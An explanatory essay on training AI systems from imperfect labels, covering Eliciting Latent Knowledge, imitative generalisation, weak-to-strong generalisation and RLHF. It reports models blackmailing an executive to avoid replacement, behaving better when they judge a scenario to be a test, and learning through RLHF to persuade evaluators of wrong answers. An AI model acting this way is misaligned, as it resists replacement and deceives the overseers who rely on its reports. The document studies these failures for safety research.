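Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared the two in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Participants could let five mice receive a painful shock or press a button to redirect it to a single mouse. Among those who only imagined the choice, 66% said they would press the button. Among those who faced live mice and believed that the shock was real, 84% pressed it. (No mouse received a shock.)

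If someone answers differently in an imagined case than in a real one, it isn't obvious which answer a developer should use as the label. A calm judgement about an imagined case may reflect the person's values better than a real decision made under pressure. The choice is easier for factual labels because the real outcome is the standard, and an imagined case is useful only if it leads to the same verdict.

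A description also includes only what its author thought was relevant. A labeller who reads that an assistant deleted some old files might approve, but might object after seeing that they included the only copy of a colleague's thesis. To check for this problem, people can label a sample of real cases both from a short description and from the full record. If the verdicts often differ, the descriptions leave out something important, and collecting more labels on them won't help.

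### Models that recognise an artificial case

Even correct labels on synthetic cases may not change how a model behaves on real ones. The 3D version of ReQueST mostly avoids this problem because its reward model is trained on imagined frames and scores only imagined frames in use. The agent chooses its actions by imagining their results.

Suppose a developer invents 1,000 situations in which a model could tamper with its tests, and labels every response correctly. If the situations share features that real work lacks, such as tidy file names or an unusually convenient chance to cheat, the model can learn to behave well only when it sees those features.

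Models can often tell test inputs from real ones. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. They scored how well models could separate the two, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

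Models can behave very differently when they conclude that a situation is a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a fictional office job in which they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test.

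These figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference, since the model's reasoning may have varied in other ways between the two groups. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising artificial situations. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often.

A developer can make synthetic cases harder to recognise by changing a single detail of a real one, as ReQueST started its imagined drives from recorded states. The developer can then test whether a separate classifier can distinguish the altered cases from untouched ones. If it can, the model being trained probably can too. Even if it can't, the model may still detect signs the classifier missed, without mentioning them in its reasoning.

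## What a model learns from systematically wrong labels

A developer may have labels that are right where people can check the answer and systematically wrong where they can't. A model trained on these labels could learn to give true answers, or it could learn to predict what the labellers would say. Both strategies give the same answers on every case people can check, so the labels for those cases can't determine which one the model learns. The two strategies differ only on cases nobody can check, which are often the ones the developer most wanted help with.

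When labels are wrong in a predictable way, a model can get a lower training loss by predicting what the labellers will say than by reporting the truth. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, all on one recognisable kind of case. A model that always reports the truth does best by giving each answer 99% confidence, for a total training loss of about 560. A model that also knows where the labellers go wrong can bring its loss close to zero. If only one of the 10,000 labels is wrong, predicting that mistake reduces the loss by only about 10, and the model's tendency to learn some kinds of rule more readily than others might outweigh that.

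### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's locks, sensors and motors, which are too complicated for a person to run. Its predictor takes a camera image and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

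The argument has six steps:

1. People can't follow the most complicated sequences of actions, so they judge those by the video alone.
2. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. The video would look perfect and get a high rating.
3. To predict that video, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. Its internal calculations therefore contain information about the theft that its output doesn't show. This is its latent knowledge.
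4. The developer can add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply training answers only for cases where they are sure what happened.
5. Two very different reporters would give those answers. A direct reporter translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A predictor of human answers works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.
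6. Both reporters match every training label, so they have the same loss.

| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct reporter | Predictor of human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

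The first two rows can supply correct training labels. If a case like the third row gets into the data, a person wrongly labels it "it is there", and training penalises the direct reporter for answering correctly.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that the labels don't guarantee that training will produce the direct reporter rather than the predictor of human answers. They find it plausible that the direct reporter would emerge, since the underlying model already represents what is happening and the reporter would only have to translate it.

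They also discuss how to protect the direct reporter from labelling mistakes. Collecting a billion labels without an error would require an error rate of around one in a billion, and taking that much care over every label might cost too much. But if training already favours the direct reporter, a few wrong labels would have an unusually large influence on the final result. A developer could search for labels with that much influence, then recheck or discard them.

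### Why better labels don't settle the question

An obvious response is to get labels for harder cases. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. The operator might know 100 weaknesses in the camera software and exploit one that an observer misses because the observer thinks of only a few others. The operator's label is then correct where the observer's would be wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer does badly.

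A reporter could instead imitate an ideal observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack based on a property of transistors that no one understands.

AI assistants could help people learn about transistors. Christiano and colleagues consider debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, and assume for the sake of argument that all of them work. The labels would then reflect the best understanding that people and honest assistants could reach together. The reporter could still learn to predict what this group would say, in which case it would be wrong wherever the predictor had learned something the group had not.

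Whether such a gap remains depends on cost. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may be much cheaper than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. If so, a developer who spends about as much on explanation as on prediction will end up with a predictor that uses facts nobody has explained. A developer with an unlimited budget might close the gap using the assistants, but by then a competitor may have released the predictor without them.

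Better labels still help. If people can judge 60% of cases alone and 95% with assistants, the share on which the two reporters might disagree falls from 40% to 5%. But the vault's system searches for the action with the best-rated video rather than picking one at random, so it can end up in the remaining 5% if tampering produces a slightly better video than real protection does.

Since the labels can't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues also look for penalties that would make training more likely to produce the direct one. A penalty on complexity might work, because a reporter that predicts human answers needs a model of how people think, while a direct reporter needs only a translation of the predictor's internal state. But that translation becomes more complex as the predictor grows, while the model of a person need not, so with a large enough predictor the penalty would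 favour the reporter that predicts human answers.

Christiano and colleagues consider penalties on computing time more promising, because a direct reporter can reuse work the predictor has already done. Another idea is to compare the reporter's answers across similar cases. If two thefts are nearly identical and the reporter mentions only the one a person could see, it is probably predicting human answers. They find possible ways around each penalty, but think some version might still work.

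### Does the worst case matter?

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" evaluates training methods through a game in which one side proposes a method and the other tries to describe a plausible situation where it would fail. One such situation is enough to reject the proposal, even if it is unlikely. A rejection therefore shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often ordinary training would go wrong.

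The test situations are also highly simplified, because the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. Real neural networks are much messier. Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works on real networks would be unlikely to fail on such a simple case, and that messiness would probably make honest reporting harder.

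According to them, people who are optimistic about the problem tend to hold one of two views. Some expect a practical method, such as training on easy questions, to produce honest answers to hard ones. Others think developers can manage with weaker models whose work people can still check in pieces, and that those models will help find a better solution.

Neither view is unreasonable, and the worst-case argument doesn't refute either. The worst case is still worth taking seriously, mainly because failures may come with little warning. A developer can test a reporter only on cases where somebody knows the truth, and a reporter that predicts human answers would pass all of those tests if it imitates the same people who know the truth.

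In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes later work on the same problem. That work aims to distinguish when a model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault from when it predicts that the diamond will only appear to.

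### A formal version of the argument

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem mathematically. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how chance events, an agent's decisions and its rewards affect one another. For a model that judges code, the diagram contains four variables:

- Y is whether the code is actually correct.
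- E is the evaluator's verdict.
- D is the model's answer.
- U is the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

Y can affect the reward only through E. If the evaluator can't see some fact about the code, that fact can't change the reward.

They call an answer honest if the model considers it the most likely to be true, and truthful if it is true, so a model can be honest but mistaken. They prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable model with enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives truthful ones. Under those conditions, if the evaluator can recognise true answers, rewarding them also rewards honesty.

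The next theorem covers evaluators who make "learnable" mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the model's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose a model gives a 99% chance that a patch crashes on empty input, and a 95% chance that the evaluator will pass it anyway. Answering "correct" earns an average reward of 0.95 and answering "faulty" earns 0.05, so any model that always maximises its reward will give the answer it believes to be false.

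If the evaluator's mistakes were random and fairly rare, honesty would still be the best policy. The theorem doesn't depend on how common the learnable mistakes are. Even if only one patch in a million crashes on empty input, the best policy is to give that patch the same label the evaluator will. A real model might never learn such a rare exception, but the theorem is about an ideal agent that always finds the best policy.

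The paper's title comes from a result about evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method selects arbitrarily among models that earn the highest possible reward, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's judgments instead of an honest one, because both earn full reward throughout training.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, since the theorem rules out only certainty, and much of its conclusion is already contained in the assumption that training favours no model over another. Real training does favour some models, and optimists hope it favours honest ones. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a solution needs a reason for training to favour the honest model that doesn't come from scoring its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest investigating feedback based on a model's internal workings.

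They also assume that the developer and the model represent the world with the same variables. If the model had no variable corresponding to "the diamond", it wouldn't be clear what an honest answer about the diamond would be.

### Imitative generalisation

One proposed remedy is to have people, rather than the network, decide how to generalize from the data to new cases. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

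Her example is a collection of labelled dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. The developer wants to label a second collection, where some huskies are on grass, but the available labellers don't know the breeds. A network might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or equally that it is any picture with a lot of white in the lower half. Both rules fit the first collection perfectly, but a person would find the second rule absurd.

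Imitative generalisation uses that judgement. It searches for a set of written instructions, z, that maximises

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photograph, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the data. The sum measures how well the instructions would lead a person to the known labels. Suppose both rules fit equally well, with a sum of −5, and log P(z) is −10 for the rule about fluffy dogs and −25 for the rule about white pixels. The scores are −15 and −30, so the search selects the rule about fluffy dogs.

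The full procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various instructions are, and how likely various labels are if the instructions are right. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.
2. The system uses these models to search for the instructions with the highest score.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge some of those too, and the models train on their answers.
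4. People use the winning instructions to label part of the second collection, and a final model learns from those labels.

Every model in this procedure imitates people on the same kind of case it trained on. People apply the instructions to the new photographs themselves, so no network has to guess how a rule about snow applies to grass. In the vault example, the instructions would contain whatever the predictor had learned about transistors, and people would use that knowledge to label cases that would otherwise have fooled them.

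How to write the instructions down is still unsolved. They must be able to express everything a network could learn, be easy to search, and be understandable to a person. People can understand ordinary text, but it is hard to search efficiently and might have to be extremely long. A husky is already hard to describe in words, and Barnes sees no clear way to explain protein folding in words.

An alternative is to give people a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". A person could then use the network without understanding every calculation. But the notes might be wrong. If a note described a snow detector as a husky detector, the network would fit the first collection just as well. A person might notice that ears, tail and coat had no effect on this "husky detector", but nobody knows whether people could check a large network this way. Barnes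 calls the method a research proposal rather than an algorithm.

Christiano and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that the description that best predicts the camera might refer only to fields and particles, or to patterns people have no words for, and never mention diamonds or thieves. A person could use it to make excellent predictions of the video and still be unable to say where the diamond is. People might quickly recognise the right translation into familiar terms once they saw it, but the developer would still need a way to find it, which is the original problem.

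### Training strong models on weak labels

Experiments can test whether models learn to copy their labellers' mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used small language models in place of fallible human labellers. The design resembles sandwiching, except that the stronger model trains on the weaker labeller's answers instead of advising it.

They first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. A larger model, the student, then trained on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. This gave three accuracies, which they combined into one measure:

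performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (larger model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the comparison model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the comparison model. A student that only reproduced its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the most successful change |
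|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half, for GPT-4 with labels from a GPT-2-level model | With the smallest supervisor, from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Larger gains for larger students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | An increase of about 10 to 20 points |

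Adding a "confidence loss" helped on language questions. This training term rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor. On chess puzzles, the researchers used a chain of models, each a little larger than the one that labelled its data. For ChatGPT answers, they first trained the student to predict the text of similar conversations, without any ratings.

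None of these changes helped in every case. The chain of models helped little with language questions and not at all with ChatGPT answers. The confidence loss depends on the student's confident answers being right, and the tests by Canavan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they are.

The students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. On questions with two possible answers, a student that was always right would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor 70% of the time. A student that agreed 80% of the time would have to share the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10% of questions. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Students also began to fit the supervisor's errors before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point would have helped considerably, but finding that point required the correct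 labels.

More encouragingly, larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller ones did, although they should have been better able to memorise its mistakes. This fits the optimists' expectation that a capable model already represents the task well and needs the labels mainly to identify it. Training on weak labels even made the correct answers easier to extract from the student's internal activity. A simple classifier using this activity was right 72% of the time before this training and 78% after, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on correct labels.

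However, people's mistakes would probably be easier to copy than a small model's. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have had far more practice at predicting what people will say than at predicting what GPT-2 will say. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their results look better than they would be with human labellers.

Some of the errors in the medical labels that Ye and colleagues studied came from a faulty script. Those errors followed a fixed rule, which is easy for a model to learn, while a small model's mistakes may follow no simple rule. This may be why the medical labels did so much damage, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

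Burns and colleagues point out that their setup also differs from the situation they wanted to imitate because the student may have seen many of these questions, or similar ones, in its original training data. Knowledge that no person has ever written down may be harder to bring out. They partly addressed this by testing image models that had learned without any labels. When trained on labels from a much weaker image classifier, these models recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap.

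The measure is also very sensitive to small changes when the supervisor and the comparison model have similar accuracy. If the supervisor is right 68% of the time and the comparison model 70%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves the result by 50 percentage points. The method did worst at predicting which answers people prefer, which is the closest of the three tasks to how developers train assistants. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest.

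### Fitting a label and optimising against it

Burns and colleagues measured how well a student predicted preferences, but they didn't go on to train an assistant to earn high scores from that student. Using any judgement as a reward like this can make labelling errors more harmful.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose a model's answers are of three kinds. Forty per cent are correct, and evaluators approve 90% of those. Another 55% are plainly wrong, and evaluators approve 10% of them. The last 5% are wrong but convincing, and evaluators approve 95%. Developers commonly train a model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The best policy under that rule is

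new share of an answer ∝ original share × exp(approval rate / β)

where β is the size of the penalty. A smaller β lets the model change more.

| | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 55% | 5% | 46% |
| β = 0.1 | 83% | under 0.1% | 17% | 91% |
| β = 0.01 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 95% |

With moderate optimisation, the model gets much better. With stronger optimisation, nearly all its answers are wrong, although the approval rate is still rising. A developer who tracked only approval would choose the last row. Checking a trusted sample of the new model's answers would reveal the problem, as long as the checkers aren't fooled by the same convincing mistakes.

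Even the moderate setting makes the evaluators less reliable. Before training, they approve about 17% of the model's wrong answers. After training with β = 0.1, they approve about 95%, because almost all the remaining wrong answers are convincing. An error rate measured on the old answers therefore no longer applies, even though the evaluators are the same.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports this effect with human evaluators on question answering and programming. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with an imperfect reward standing in for human approval, increased the evaluators' false positives more than it increased correctness. The models became better at persuading people, even of wrong answers.

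To test whether the reward was the cause, the researchers then replaced it with a nearly perfect one. A model received this reward only if its answer to a question was correct, or if its program passed every test in the benchmark. Correctness went up, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. This is good evidence that the models learned to mislead because of the imperfect reward, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

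On the question-answering task, however, the accurate reward gave the models no incentive to explain their answers well. Evaluators generally found the explanations unconvincing and often marked themselves as unsure, even though more of the answers were now right.
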